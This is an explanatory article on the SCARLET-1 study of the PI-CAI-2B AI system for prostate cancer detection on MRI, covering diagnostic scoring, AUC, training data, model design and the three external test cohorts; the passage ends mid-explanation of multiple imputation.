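# The SCARLET-1 study of AI for detecting prostate cancer on MRI

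## Prostate MRI and how a diagnostic test is scored

SCARLET-1 is a study of PI-CAI-2B, an artificial intelligence (AI) system for detecting prostate cancer on MRI scans. *Radiology* published it in October 2026, with Anindo Saha of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands as first author. The study reports the system's AUC, which measures how well a test ranks men with cancer above men without it, from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for a perfect ranking. The system reached AUCs of 0.86, 0.84 and 0.89 in three groups of men from studies that had supplied no training data. Saha's team concluded that its performance was "comparable to standard-of-care radiology readings" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*).

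### From a blood test to a grade

The prostate is a walnut-sized gland below a man's bladder. Prostate cancer is common, and much of it grows so slowly that it never causes harm. Doctors therefore want a test that detects dangerous tumours but not harmless ones, which is harder than just detecting cancer.

A PSA test measures prostate-specific antigen, a protein made by the prostate that leaks into the blood in small amounts. Cancer can raise the level, but so can inflammation or the ordinary enlargement that comes with age, so a high reading is only a reason to investigate further. The usual cutoff is 3 nanograms per millilitre, according to a 2026 review by Wallström, Jäderling and colleagues, *Ongoing and completed clinical trials on prostate cancer screening using MRI*.

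Twenty years ago, the next step would have been a systematic biopsy. A urologist used ultrasound to guide the needle and took 10 to 12 samples from across the prostate without knowing where a tumour might be. The needle could miss an important cancer or hit a tiny, harmless one by chance.

A man with suspected prostate cancer now has an MRI scan first, as guidelines in Europe, the UK and the US recommend. The short version, biparametric MRI, combines T2-weighted images, which show the anatomy of the gland, with diffusion-weighted images, which show how freely water molecules move through the tissue. Tumours tend to stand out on diffusion-weighted images because their crowded cells leave water less room to move. A modern scanner can produce both kinds of image in under ten minutes. The longer version, multiparametric MRI, adds an injected contrast agent and takes 30 to 40 minutes. HospiMedica's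 *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* reports that the PRIME trial, whose patients later became one of SCARLET-1's three test groups, found the shorter scan just as accurate.

A radiologist then gives each suspicious area on the images a PI-RADS (Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System) score for how likely it is to be a clinically significant cancer. A patient guide from the Radiological Society of North America and the American College of Radiology (2025), *How to Read Your Prostate MRI Report*, describes scores 1 to 5 as very low, low, intermediate, high and very high. Doctors use the man's highest score to decide what happens next. If he has a suspected cancer and scores 3 or above, he normally has a biopsy. Some screening studies require a score of at least 4, because most of the men they invite are healthy. A man who scores 1 or 2 usually doesn't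 have a biopsy, so nobody finds out for certain whether the scan missed a cancer.

Suppose our man scores a 4 and has a biopsy. The doctor takes two to four samples from the suspicious spot and, if there is also a systematic biopsy, six to 16 more from the rest of the gland. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), the protocol that the SCARLET-1 team posted in August 2025, before the results, describes this procedure. A pathologist stains the samples and judges under a microscope how far the cancer has lost the structure of normal prostate tissue. The traditional result is a Gleason score, the sum of the grades of two growth patterns in the sample, which pathologists now translate into a grade group from 1 to 5.

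| Grade group | Gleason score | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 or lower | Low-grade |
| 2 | 7 (3+4) | Favourable intermediate |
| 3 | 7 (4+3) | Unfavourable intermediate |
| 4 | 8 | High-grade |
| 5 | 9–10 | Highest-grade |

Groups 2 and 3 both have a Gleason score of 7, but the milder pattern 3 predominates in group 2 and the more aggressive pattern 4 in group 3. SCARLET-1 defines "significant cancer" as grade group 2 or higher, and the AI system is meant to detect only those cancers. If two kinds of biopsy give a man different grades, the study uses the higher one. If surgeons later remove his prostate, the grade from the whole gland replaces the biopsy grade.

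Figures from Sweden, where several regions run organized testing, illustrate how many men reach each stage. Wallström and colleagues report that in the first round of invitations to 50-year-olds in the three most populous regions, 23,855 men took part and 699 had a PSA of 3 or more. Of the 645 who had an MRI, 236 had a suspicious area and 221 had a biopsy. The biopsies found significant cancer in 93 men. The other 128 biopsies were unnecessary in SCARLET-1's sense, though this could be known only afterward. The programme already used MRI and further risk criteria to avoid such biopsies.

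### The trouble with finding grade group 1

Some of those biopsies will have found a cancer of grade group 1, which has little or no potential to spread. Finding one can still harm the patient. He may choose surgery or radiotherapy, either of which can leave him incontinent or impotent, or he may choose monitoring, which means years of further blood tests, scans and biopsies. If the tumour would never have caused symptoms in his lifetime, he gains nothing from any of this. Detecting such a tumour is called overdiagnosis, and it differs from a false alarm because the disease is real and the pathologist identified it correctly.

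Overdiagnosis is the main reason most countries have not adopted PSA screening for all men. The large European screening trial, which used PSA and systematic biopsy, recently reported 23 years of follow-up. Screening lowered deaths from prostate cancer by 13 percent, preventing one death for every 456 men invited and 12 diagnosed. Some of the other eleven may have avoided advanced disease, but screening did not save their lives, and many of them were treated. The balance looked better in the Gothenburg part of the trial, where screening reduced deaths from prostate cancer by 29 percent, with nine diagnoses for each death prevented.

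MRI improves this trade-off considerably because it shows significant cancers well and low-grade ones poorly. The evidence comes from a second Gothenburg trial, which randomized men to different biopsy policies. Some had systematic biopsies whatever the scan showed; others had a biopsy only if the scan looked suspicious, and only from the suspicious spot. The second policy cut the risk of a grade group 1 diagnosis by about half in the first round of screening and by three quarters in later rounds. However, systematic biopsies in men with clean scans found ten grade group 2 cancers that the second policy would have left for later. Whether ten delayed diagnoses among thousands of men is acceptable depends on how those cancers behave, and the follow-up so far is short. After four years, only one high-grade or advanced cancer in the trial had occurred in a man with a negative scan.

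### Why two radiologists see different things

These gains depend on a skilled reading of the scan. PI-RADS provides criteria, but the radiologist still has to judge whether a dark patch is distinct enough, or a diffusion signal abnormal enough, to meet them. Inflammation can look like cancer, diffusion images are prone to distortion, and poor image quality produces false positives. Naoki Takahashi, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, says in Applied Radiology's *Fully Automated AI Model Detects Prostate Cancer on MRI* that more experienced readers tend to perform better.

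Even experienced radiologists find many scans ambiguous. PROBASE, a German screening trial, offered MRI to 45-year-olds with a raised PSA. Men of that age have small, dense prostates, often with inflammatory changes. Local radiologists gave 43 percent of the scans a PI-RADS score of 3, the "undetermined" category. Central reviewers then reread the scans and gave 48 percent that score.

Saha and colleagues measured this disagreement using data from their 2024 PI-CAI study, in which 62 radiologists from 20 countries read scans from a set of 400, with a median of 18 readers per scan. The researchers took every pair of radiologists who had read the same scan and counted how often both put it on the same side of the PI-RADS 3 threshold. The pairs agreed 73.4 percent of the time. (Two people tossing coins would agree half the time.) Agreement was 88.7 percent for men with significant cancer and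 65.8 percent for men without it. So if two radiologists read the scan of a man without significant cancer, there is about a one in three chance that they will differ on whether he needs a biopsy.

One remedy is to send every scan to one or two specialists. When Swedish programmes added a central review of locally read scans, a larger share of the positive scans led to a diagnosis of significant cancer, and regions differed less from one another. But specialists are scarce, and demand is rising faster than their number. ZorgKrant.nl's *Prostaatkanker nauwkeurig opgespoord door AI* (2026), which carries Radboud's press release on SCARLET-1, reports that the number of men diagnosed each year is expected to double over the next twenty years, to about three million worldwide. MRI is now the standard first step, so each suspected case adds a scan to read. HospiMedica cites projections of a shortfall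 of around 40 percent in the radiologist workforce within the next few years.

Screening would add many more MRI scans. TRANSFORM, a British trial whose pilot began in November 2025, plans to enrol about half a million men, and all four strategies in its pilot use MRI before biopsy. More than two thirds of the scans in a screening programme are typically negative, and the share is higher in repeat rounds. In the second Gothenburg trial, nine out of ten men with a clean scan had another clean scan two years later. Software looks most useful for this kind of work, which is repetitive and mostly uneventful but requires a trained reader. A system that raises too many false alarms would also do the most damage here, because nearly all the men are healthy.

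### Ten men and a threshold

The usual measures of how well such software performs are simple but easy to confuse. Suppose ten men have had a scan, and a program has given each man a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more suspicion of cancer. Biopsies have since shown which of the men have significant cancer.

| Man | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
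| Score | 92 | 81 | 66 | 58 | 47 | 35 | 29 | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| Significant cancer | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

Three of the ten have significant cancer, so the prevalence, the share of a group that has the disease, is 30 percent.

To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which a scan counts as positive and the man goes on to biopsy. With a threshold of 40, men A to E are positive, including all three men with cancer. Sensitivity is the share of men with significant cancer whom the test flags, which here is 3 out of 3, or 100 percent. Specificity is the share of men without significant cancer whom the test clears. Here it is 5 out of 7, or 71 percent, because C and D test positive and have biopsies they did not need.

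Now move the threshold and leave the scores alone.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Unnecessary biopsies | Missed cancers | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 43% | 4 | 0 | 6 of 10 |
| 40 | 100% | 71% | 2 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 70 | 67% | 100% | 0 | 1 | 9 of 10 |

Every row of the table shows the same program at a different threshold. At a threshold of 70, the program classifies the most men correctly, but it misses man E's cancer. Counting correct results gives a missed cancer and a needless biopsy equal weight, which hardly any patient would do.

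Radiologists face the same choice when they decide which PI-RADS score should lead to a biopsy. Among the 45-year-olds in PROBASE, a cutoff of 3 gave a specificity of 28 percent, and a cutoff of 4 gave 88 percent. A test's sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on the chosen cutoff. If one system has higher sensitivity and another has higher specificity, they may be equally good at telling the two kinds of scan apart and differ only in their cutoffs.

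### Counting pairs

The AUC gets around this by leaving the threshold out. Pick one man with significant cancer and one man without it, and check whether the program gave the first man the higher score. Then do the same for every possible pair. With three men in one group and seven in the other, there are 21 pairs. Man A outscores all seven men without cancer, and so does man B. Man E, with 47, outscores five of them and loses to C and D. That makes 7 + 7 + 5 = 19 correctly ordered pairs out of 21, and

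AUC = 19 / 21 ≈ 0.90.

A tied pair counts as half correct. A program that assigned scores at random would order about half the pairs correctly and so score about 0.5.

AUC stands for "area under the curve", and measuring that area is another way to get the same number. The curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the share of men without cancer whom the test wrongly flags on the horizontal axis, as the threshold falls from its highest value. In the example, the curve first rises to 2/3 as the test flags A and B. It then moves 2/7 to the right as the test flags C and D, rises to 1 with E, and stays level for the remaining 5/7. The area beneath it is (2/7 × 2/3) + (5/7 × 1) = 19/21, which equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

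The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the table were halved, the AUC would still be 0.90, but a threshold of 40 would flag only two men, A and B. So a good AUC does not guarantee that a score of 47 means a 47 percent chance of cancer, or that a threshold chosen in one hospital will suit another. The AUC also gives weight to thresholds that no clinic would consider, such as one that misses half the cancers. It is still a sensible first number to check, because no threshold will work well if a program cannot put the men in roughly the right order.

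The AUC is not the share of men who get the right diagnosis, although the common phrasing in Hall's report, "an 89 percent AUC", invites that misreading. The AUC is calculated from pairs of men, one with significant cancer and one without. In a clinic, patients come one at a time, mostly without significant cancer, and each needs a yes or a no. In the example above, the AUC is 0.90 throughout, while the share of correct verdicts is 60, 80 or 90 percent depending on the threshold.

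The two numbers differ more when prevalence is lower. If ten men with the same score replace each of the seven men without cancer, the group has 73 men, about 4 percent of whom have significant cancer. The AUC does not change (190 of 210 pairs are in the right order), and neither do sensitivity and specificity at a threshold of 40. But the program now flags 23 men instead of five, and still only three of them have cancer. The chance that a flagged man has significant cancer falls from 60 percent to 13 percent, and the share of right verdicts falls from 80 percent to 73. Prevalence differs by roughly this much between a hospital clinic and a screening programme. The SCARLET-1 protocol put it at 30 percent in the PRIME group, who were men with suspected cancer, and at 17 and 4 percent in its two screening groups.

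Before they tested anything, Saha and colleagues ran a larger version of this exercise with 1,000 simulated patients at 30 percent prevalence. A simulated system with an AUC of 0.90 correctly classified 82.5 percent of them at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity. At a looser threshold, set to clear about as many healthy men as radiologists do with a cutoff at PI-RADS 3, the same system was right for 68.5 percent. Even a nearly perfect system, with an AUC of 0.99, was right for only 69.9 percent at that threshold, because it found every cancer but also flagged 43 percent of the men without cancer.

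The published results also show that a higher AUC does not always come with more correct verdicts. *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (Yesil, 2026) lists each group's AUC and the share of men for whom the system's verdict matched the diagnosis they had received in ordinary care. In the Swedish screening group, STHLM3-MRI, the AUC was 0.89 and the verdicts matched in 87.9 percent of cases. The British screening group, IP1-PROSTAGRAM, had a lower AUC of 0.84, but the verdicts matched almost as often, in 87.7 percent of cases. PRIME had the middle AUC, 0.86, and the lowest match rate, 83.0 percent. At a prevalence of about 4 percent, which the protocol assumed for the British group, a program that cleared every man without looking at his scan would find no cancers but still match the diagnosis about 96 percent of the time.

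## The training scans and the model

How well a system's AUC holds up at a new hospital depends a good deal on its training scans. PI-CAI-2B was trained on two collections of roughly equal size. The Radboud group and its partners assembled the older one for the PI-CAI (Prostate Imaging: Cancer AI) study, which also produced the algorithm behind the new system. Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, describe 10,207 scans of 9,129 men, made between 2012 and 2021 at three centres in the Netherlands and one in Norway. Pathologists confirmed significant cancer in 2,440 of these cases.

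### An open competition

The researchers found their algorithms through a public competition. It opened in June 2022, when PI-CAI announced on its website that anyone could train on 1,500 of the scans. More than 320 teams took part, according to Imaging Technology News' *Guerbet Wins PI-CAI Grand Challenge*. UroToday's *PI-CAI Study Evaluates AI for Detecting Prostate Cancer on MRI* (2025) reports over 1,500 participants from 50 countries. Each algorithm had to do roughly what a radiologist does. PI-CAI's *Tasks* explains that it had to mark the lesions (abnormal spots) that might be significant cancer, give a likelihood for each, and then give one score for the whole patient. The organisers ranked the entries on 1,000 test scans that they had hidden from the teams.

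In a second round, the organisers themselves retrained the best algorithms on 9,107 scans, including 7,607 that they had never released. One of these algorithms came from Guerbet Research, part of a French company that makes contrast agents. *Deep learning for detection and diagnosis of prostate cancer from bpMRI* (Debs, Routier and colleagues, 2022) reported an AUC of 0.889 on the hidden scans after training on the 1,500 public scans and 158 from another public dataset. After the retraining, the AUC was 0.934, according to *DataScientX (N. Debs, A. Routier, et al.; France) algorithm trained on PI-CAI*, a technical page on Grand Challenge, the platform that hosted the competition. The share of pairs in the wrong order fell from about 11 percent to under 7. The extra scans may not explain the whole gain, because the retrained version also had a different lesion detector.

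Guerbet's algorithm comes first in PI-CAI's *Challenge Outcomes*. The next four come from teams at the University of Sydney, the University of Science and Technology in Hefei, Stanford University and Istanbul Technical University. PI-CAI-1 combines all five with equal weight. Such a combination, called an ensemble, often does better than its members because their mistakes partly cancel out.

### Sixty-two radiologists and the original readers

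The researchers then compared PI-CAI-1 with two sets of human readings. For the first, the 62 radiologists, with a median of seven years' experience of prostate MRI, read 400 of the test scans. They saw the full multiparametric scans, while the system used only the biparametric images. The system still ranked the men more accurately by their likelihood of cancer, with an AUC of 0.91 (95 percent confidence interval 0.87 to 0.94) against 0.86 (0.83 to 0.89) for the radiologists as a group.

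With a cutoff at PI-RADS 3, the radiologists had an average sensitivity of 89.4 percent and a specificity of 57.7 percent. When the researchers set the system's threshold to match that sensitivity, it produced 50.4 percent fewer false positives, meaning flagged men who had no significant cancer. Of the 400 men, 267 had no significant cancer, so the average radiologist would have wrongly flagged about 113 of them and the system about 56. The system also flagged 20 percent fewer men with grade group 1 cancer, the kind that leads to overdiagnosis. When the researchers matched the radiologists' specificity instead, the system found 6.8 percent more significant cancers, which is eight or nine more among the 133 men who had one.

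The result is impressive, but the way the algorithms were chosen may have biased it in the system's favour. The organisers had ranked the competition entries on the hidden test scans, and the 400 scans came from that same set. Algorithms that happened to suit those scans were therefore slightly more likely to end up in the ensemble. With 1,000 scans and five winners, the effect is probably small.

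The second comparison used all 1,000 test scans and the readings the hospitals' own radiologists made at the time. Sayyid and Klaassen, in *PI-CAI Challenge*, stress that these radiologists were not the 62 recruited for the study. They had also worked under better conditions, with access to the patient's history and to colleagues they could consult. At their PI-RADS 3 cutoff, they had a sensitivity of 96.1 percent and a specificity of 69.0 percent. At the same sensitivity, the system had a specificity of 68.9 percent, a difference of less than one man in a set of this size.

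This comparison was meant to show non-inferiority, which means ruling out that the system is worse by more than a fixed margin, here 5 percentage points. The 2024 paper concluded that "non-inferiority was not confirmed", and The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* repeated that conclusion. The published numbers don't fit that conclusion well, because the confidence interval for the difference in specificity reached down to −4 points, which is inside the margin and would normally count as success. Either way, PI-CAI-1 roughly matched the original readers and did not beat them.

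The original readers had an advantage because their readings had helped decide who had a biopsy and where the needle went. A cancer they overlooked would count against them only if it was found later. The researchers reduced this problem by following the men for at least three years, with a median of five. Even so, the two comparisons together suggest that much of the system's lead over the 62 radiologists arose because the radiologists were reading alone, without the help they would have had at work.

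### Three Dutch hospitals

All of PI-CAI-1's training scans came from the three Dutch centres, and so did 803 of the 1,000 test scans. The other 197 test scans came from a Norwegian hospital that had supplied no training scans.

The brightness of a T2-weighted MRI image has no fixed unit and varies with the scanner and its settings, so a network can come to depend on the look of one manufacturer's images without anyone noticing. The PI-CAI scans came from nine types of scanner, all made by Siemens or Philips. The four hospitals were specialist referral centres, where image quality and expertise are probably better than average. They did not record the men's ethnicity, so nobody could check whether the system worked equally well across ethnic groups. Nearly a quarter of the cases had significant cancer, far more than some screening programmes would find.

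The study could not show whether PI-CAI-1 would have failed elsewhere, and its organisers acknowledged this. The Grand Challenge page for Guerbet's retrained algorithm warns against using it "in an external setting without further evaluation". In the SCARLET-1 protocol, Saha and colleagues write that the earlier system's performance remained unconfirmed in population screening, in clinics with poorer images and in multiethnic populations.

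### From three images to one score

The obvious remedy was to train on scans from many more hospitals, but PI-CAI-1 was awkward to retrain. Each of its five algorithms was itself an ensemble of neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, that are learned from examples. Training them all took thousands of GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). For PI-CAI-2B, the team therefore kept only a variant of Guerbet's algorithm and updated it to handle a larger and more varied collection of scans.

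Saha and colleagues describe PI-CAI-2B only briefly, and Guerbet keeps the source code private. The most complete public account of the method is the Grand Challenge page for the 2023 version. Some details will have changed since then, but the page explains how algorithms of this family turn a scan into a score.

The model takes one T2-weighted image and two images from the diffusion scan. The high b-value image uses diffusion weighting so strong that most tissue fades, while places where water barely moves stay bright. The ADC (apparent diffusion coefficient) map estimates how freely water moves at each point. Tumours tend to restrict water movement, so they usually appear bright on the high b-value image and dark on the ADC map.

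These images have to line up before a program can compare them. The scanner takes them minutes apart, and the prostate can shift in between if the man or his bowel gas moves. The 2023 version put all three images on the same grid but did not correct for such shifts. PI-CAI-2B adds a registration step, which adjusts the images until the same piece of tissue has the same coordinates in each.

A first network then outlines the prostate. The algorithm uses this outline to calculate the gland's volume and to crop away the surrounding pelvis, so that the next network processes mainly the gland.

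The networks in the 2023 version are U-Nets. The first half of a U-Net, the encoder, passes the image through successive layers of filters. The early layers detect edges and textures, and the later ones combine these into larger patterns, or features. The second half turns the features into a map with a probability for every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. PI-CAI-2B has a larger encoder than its predecessor to make use of the larger training set.

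Guerbet's team deliberately built the lesion network to mark too much rather than too little. During training, a network needs a measure of how far its output is from the right answer, and the team used one based partly on the Tversky index:

Tversky index = TP / (TP + 0.3 × FP + 0.7 × FN)

TP is the number of tumour voxels that the network marked, FP the number of healthy voxels it marked by mistake and FN the number of tumour voxels it missed. The team chose a weight of 0.7 for missed voxels, which is usually paired with 0.3 for voxels marked by mistake. For a tumour of 100 voxels, a network that marks 80 of them and nothing else scores 80 / (80 + 0.7 × 20), or 0.85. A network that marks all 100 and another 20 outside the tumour scores 100 / (100 + 0.3 × 20), or 0.94. Both make 20 mistakes, but training favours the second. Marking too much does little harm because later steps can still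 give the lesion a low score, but they cannot recover a lesion that the network never marked.

The algorithm next discards every voxel with a probability of 0.1 or less. It groups the remaining voxels into candidate lesions and averages the probabilities within each. Another network, trained as a detector, draws boxes around suspicious regions in the same images. A box counts only if it overlaps enough with a candidate lesion and at least a tenth of the box lies inside the prostate.

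Finally, a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability, combines three numbers for each lesion: the average voxel probability, the detector's score and the PSA density (the man's PSA level divided by the volume of his prostate). The algorithm also scores the whole case. In SCARLET-1 this score runs from 0 to 100, and the researchers apply a threshold to it.

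It is unclear whether PI-CAI-2B still uses PSA density. Saha and colleagues list age, PSA level and prostate volume as inputs for PI-CAI-1, but they name no clinical inputs for PI-CAI-2B. Since the new system is a variant of Guerbet's algorithm, it probably uses PSA density too. This matters to hospitals because the 2023 version replaced a missing PSA value with the average from its training data, which came from men suspected of having cancer. The effect may be slight, though. Debs and colleagues found that PSA density carried little weight in their original formula, so nearly all of the score came from the images.

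The lesion map matters because a doctor needs to know where to aim the biopsy needle. A system can give a man with cancer a high score because of a harmless spot on the wrong side of his prostate, and that still improves its AUC. Guerbet's retrained algorithm had an AUC of 0.934, but it found only 80 percent of the significant lesions when the organisers allowed it as many false positives per scan as the original radiologists had produced at PI-RADS 3. The SCARLET-1 protocol specifies performance measures only for whole cases, so the study was not designed to show whether PI-CAI-2B locates lesions correctly.

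Dropping four of the five algorithms saved a great deal of computing:

| | PI-CAI-1 | PI-CAI-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 5 | 1 |
| Training scans | 9,107 | 18,371 |
| Training time | Thousands of GPU hours | About 800 GPU hours |
| Time per case | 30.5 minutes | 4–7 minutes (estimate) |

The time for PI-CAI-1 is an average on an ordinary cloud graphics processor. At that rate, one processor would need more than two days to process a hundred scans. PI-CAI-2B would take seven to 12 hours, including aligning the images and outlining the prostate. That is roughly four to eight times as fast, which makes same-day results realistic for a busy department.

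### The second collection

The newer scans came from two research projects funded by the European Union, ProCAncer-I and COMFORT, and from eight other centres. These are in Amsterdam and Zwolle in the Netherlands; Evanston, San Francisco and Los Angeles in the United States; and Guangzhou, Hanoi and Nairobi. The newer collection is almost the same size as the older one but far more varied.

| | PI-CAI collection | Newer collection |
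|---|---|---|
| Scans | 10,207 | 10,264 |
| Men | 9,129 | 10,149 |
| Years | 2012–2021 | 2012–2024 |
| Cities | 4 | 22 |
| Countries | 2 | 13 |
| Types of scanner | 9 | 34 |
| Manufacturers | 2 | 6 |
| Scans for training | 9,107 | 9,264 |
| Scans for tuning | 100 | none |
| Scans for internal testing | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The two training sets contain 18,371 scans from 17,178 men. Saha and colleagues say the scans came from 26 cities in 14 countries. That count seems to include the Norwegian centre, which supplied test scans for PI-CAI but no training scans, so the training scans probably came from 13 countries. Half of the training scans came from three Dutch centres. The protocol does not break down the other half by country, so it is unclear how much the system learned from, say, Kenyan or Vietnamese patients. The team has ethnicity data for only 2,435 scans in the newer collection, all from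 San Francisco and Evanston.

Hall reports a slightly larger training set for the published study, 18,471 scans. The difference of 100 equals the number of PI-CAI tuning scans, which developers use to adjust settings during training, so Hall's figure may include them. Hall's overall total of 22,445 supports this, since it equals the 18,471 scans plus the 2,000 internal test scans and the 1,974 scans in the three outside groups, with no tuning scans counted separately. The protocol had planned for 22,481 scans. The missing 36 all come from the outside groups, so the training data apparently did not change between the plan and the paper.

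A lesion network learns from scans on which someone has outlined the tumours, and outlining thousands of tumours by hand would take experts a very long time. In *Scalable Clinical Annotation with Location Evidence (SCALE)*, Bosma, Builtjes and colleagues (2025) automated this work. Their method labels the voxels using whatever the hospital recorded about a tumour's location, such as a description in a medical report or the coordinates of a biopsy needle. They applied it to 17,896 scans from 24 hospitals in ten countries. The model they trained on these labels reached an AUC of 0.856 on 1,561 test scans from 19 hospitals, compared with 0.844 for standard supervised training. Saha and colleagues developed PI-CAI-2B's algorithm during the SCALE work, although the protocol does not specify how they labelled the scans for SCARLET-1.

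### The old system against the new

The protocol includes a direct comparison of the two systems on the 1,000 internal test scans from the newer collection. Saha and colleagues expected PI-CAI-1 to do worse on these scans than it had on Dutch and Norwegian ones, and worse than PI-CAI-2B. The comparison favours PI-CAI-2B because it was trained on other patients from every hospital involved, and PI-CAI-1 was not. A better result for PI-CAI-2B would show that training on a hospital's scans helps, but not that PI-CAI-2B is more accurate at hospitals new to both systems. The team also planned to run PI-CAI-2B on the original 1,000 PI-CAI test scans, to check whether it did worse than PI-CAI-1 on them.

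Hall's account of the published paper gives results only for the outside groups. The closest available comparison comes from Bosma and colleagues, whose model beat the PI-CAI ensemble by a very small margin, 0.006 in AUC. On the same test scans, a slightly larger lead of 0.007 over another labelling method was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). On this evidence, the case for the single algorithm is that it does about as well as five with a fraction of the computing.

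The same comparison implies an AUC of about 0.85 for the older ensemble, down from 0.91 in the study with 62 radiologists. The two test sets contain different men, so one may have been harder, but Saha's team had predicted such a drop for a system trained at three Dutch centres.

Small test sets are little help in choosing between such similar systems. In April 2025, the SCALE algorithm reached an AUC of 0.897 on the competition's tuning scans, with a confidence interval from 0.828 to 0.954 (PI-CAI, 2025). Guerbet's retrained algorithm ranked ninth on the tuning scans but first on the 1,000 test scans.

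## Testing the system in three outside groups of men

About nine in ten of the internal test scans came from hospitals whose other scans had been used to train PI-CAI-2B, so they were a fairly easy test. For a harder test, Saha's team took scans from three finished trials: PRIME, STHLM3-MRI and IP1-PROSTAGRAM. The protocol lists 26 cities for the training and internal test data, 20 for the outside groups and 46 altogether, so no city supplied both. Four countries supplied both, since the two sets cover 14 and 12 countries but only 22 altogether. *CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), the protocol of a separate London study that reuses the system, also describes the three groups as external test data only.

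### Three routes to a scan

PRIME's 476 men most closely resemble the patients who have prostate MRI today. All had suspected cancer and no earlier biopsy. They had their scans between March 2023 and May 2024 in 18 cities in 11 countries across Europe, the Americas, Asia and Australia. The trial compared the short scan with the long one in the same men. For planning, Saha and colleagues assumed that 30 percent of the men, or about 143, had significant cancer.

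The men in STHLM3-MRI were under no such suspicion. Researchers in Stockholm invited men aged 50 to 74 by post, and 12,750 enrolled. Abbadi, Eklund and colleagues (2025) describe the screening in *Evaluating the performance of existing tools to predict clinically significant prostate cancer*. Each man had a PSA test. If the result was 1.5 or more, he also had a Stockholm3 test, which estimates risk from PSA, other blood proteins, genetic markers and facts such as age. A man qualified for a 16-minute biparametric scan if his PSA was at least 3, or if it was between 1.5 and 3 and his Stockholm3 risk was at least 11 percent.

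Most of the 12,750 men never had a scan, mainly because their blood tests were reassuring. So although this is a screening group, the men in it had already had a worrying blood test result. The protocol lists 1,143 men scanned between February 2018 and March 2020, and assumes that 17 percent of them (about 194) had significant cancer. The published analysis includes 1,108. Wallström and colleagues report a slightly higher share, 21 percent, among the 929 men in the trial who had a PSA of at least 3 and were due to have MRI. The share is probably lower in the SCARLET-1 group because it also includes men with a lower PSA but a worrying Stockholm3 result.

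IP1-PROSTAGRAM used MRI as a first test. Family doctors in and around London invited 2,034 men aged 50 to 69, and 408 of them completed a PSA test, an MRI scan and an ultrasound scan, whatever the other tests showed. The trial's radiologists found 43 of the MRI scans suspicious, using a cutoff of PI-RADS 4, and 11 of those men had significant cancer. That is one cancer for every 37 scans. SCARLET-1's protocol includes 391 of the men and the published paper 390. Saha's team assumed a prevalence of 4 percent, or about 16 men, which is more than 11 presumably because the other tests led to biopsies too. (The protocol's general entry criteria ask for a raised PSA, a raised Stockholm3 score or an abnormal rectal examination. Many of these men can't have met them.)

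| | PRIME | STHLM3-MRI | IP1-PROSTAGRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the scan | Suspected cancer | Screening, after a blood test | Screening, as a first test |
| Men in the protocol | 476 | 1,143 | 391 |
| Men in the published paper | 476 | 1,108 | 390 |
| Types of scanner | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Manufacturers | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumed share with significant cancer | 30% | 17% | 4% |
| Men without a biopsy | 156 (33%) | 765 (67%) | 229 (59%) |

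The outside test was less global, by number of men, than the paper's title suggests. The full title, as ZorgKrant.nl gives it, ends with "in Global Populations: The SCARLET-1 Study", but three quarters of the men lived in or near Stockholm or London, and PRIME contributed an average of 43 men per country.

### Deciding who had cancer

The researchers scored the system against each man's standard-of-care diagnosis. For men who had a biopsy, this was the pathologists' grade. For men who did not, at least two expert radiologists had to agree that the scan was clear, meaning a PI-RADS score of 1 or 2. The radiologists could look at the man's history and consult colleagues. A man counted as positive only if a pathologist found significant cancer, so every man without a biopsy counted as negative.

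Of the 2,010 men in the protocol, 1,150 had no biopsy, which follows from ordinary practice. In Stockholm, a score of 3 or more led to targeted and systematic biopsies. The review *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era* reports that doctors generally omitted the biopsy after a negative scan unless the man's Stockholm3 risk was very high. In the PI-CAI study, the researchers had followed men for years to find out whether a negative scan had missed cancer, but here they had no such follow-up for most men with negative scans.

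Suppose a Stockholm man has a tumour that hardly shows on MRI. The radiologists score his scan 2, so he goes home without a biopsy and is recorded as free of significant cancer. A low score from PI-CAI-2B would then count as correct, and a high score as a false alarm. Because of this verification bias, the system's measured accuracy against the uncorrected record rises when it repeats the radiologists' misses and falls when it catches them. Saha and colleagues expected the bias to also push the radiologists' apparent sensitivity close to 100 percent, since a cancer the radiologists overlooked would hardly ever enter the record.

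Leaving out the men without a biopsy would not solve the problem. The Stockholm group would shrink to 378 men. About half of them would have significant cancer, and nearly all the others would have had suspicious-looking scans. Removing the easy cases would lower the AUC regardless of the system's quality.

The evidence from London is better than one might expect when 59 percent of the men had no biopsy. Of the 391 men, 162 had a biopsy, although the trial's radiologists had called only 43 scans suspicious. Most of those biopsies must have followed a raised PSA, an abnormal ultrasound or an MRI score of 3. Some men therefore had a biopsy even though their MRI scans looked clear, and these biopsies can reveal missed cancers.

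Studies often assume that the remaining men are all healthy. Huang and colleagues do this, following the PI-CAI convention that men with a score of 1 or 2 and no biopsy are free of significant cancer. SCARLET-1 does the same for its main criterion, agreement with the standard-of-care diagnosis, but Saha's team planned a correction for the AUC.

### A hundred sets of outcomes

The correction is called multiple imputation. It makes many copies of the data, fills the gaps in each copy with a different set of plausible values, analyses every copy and combines the results.

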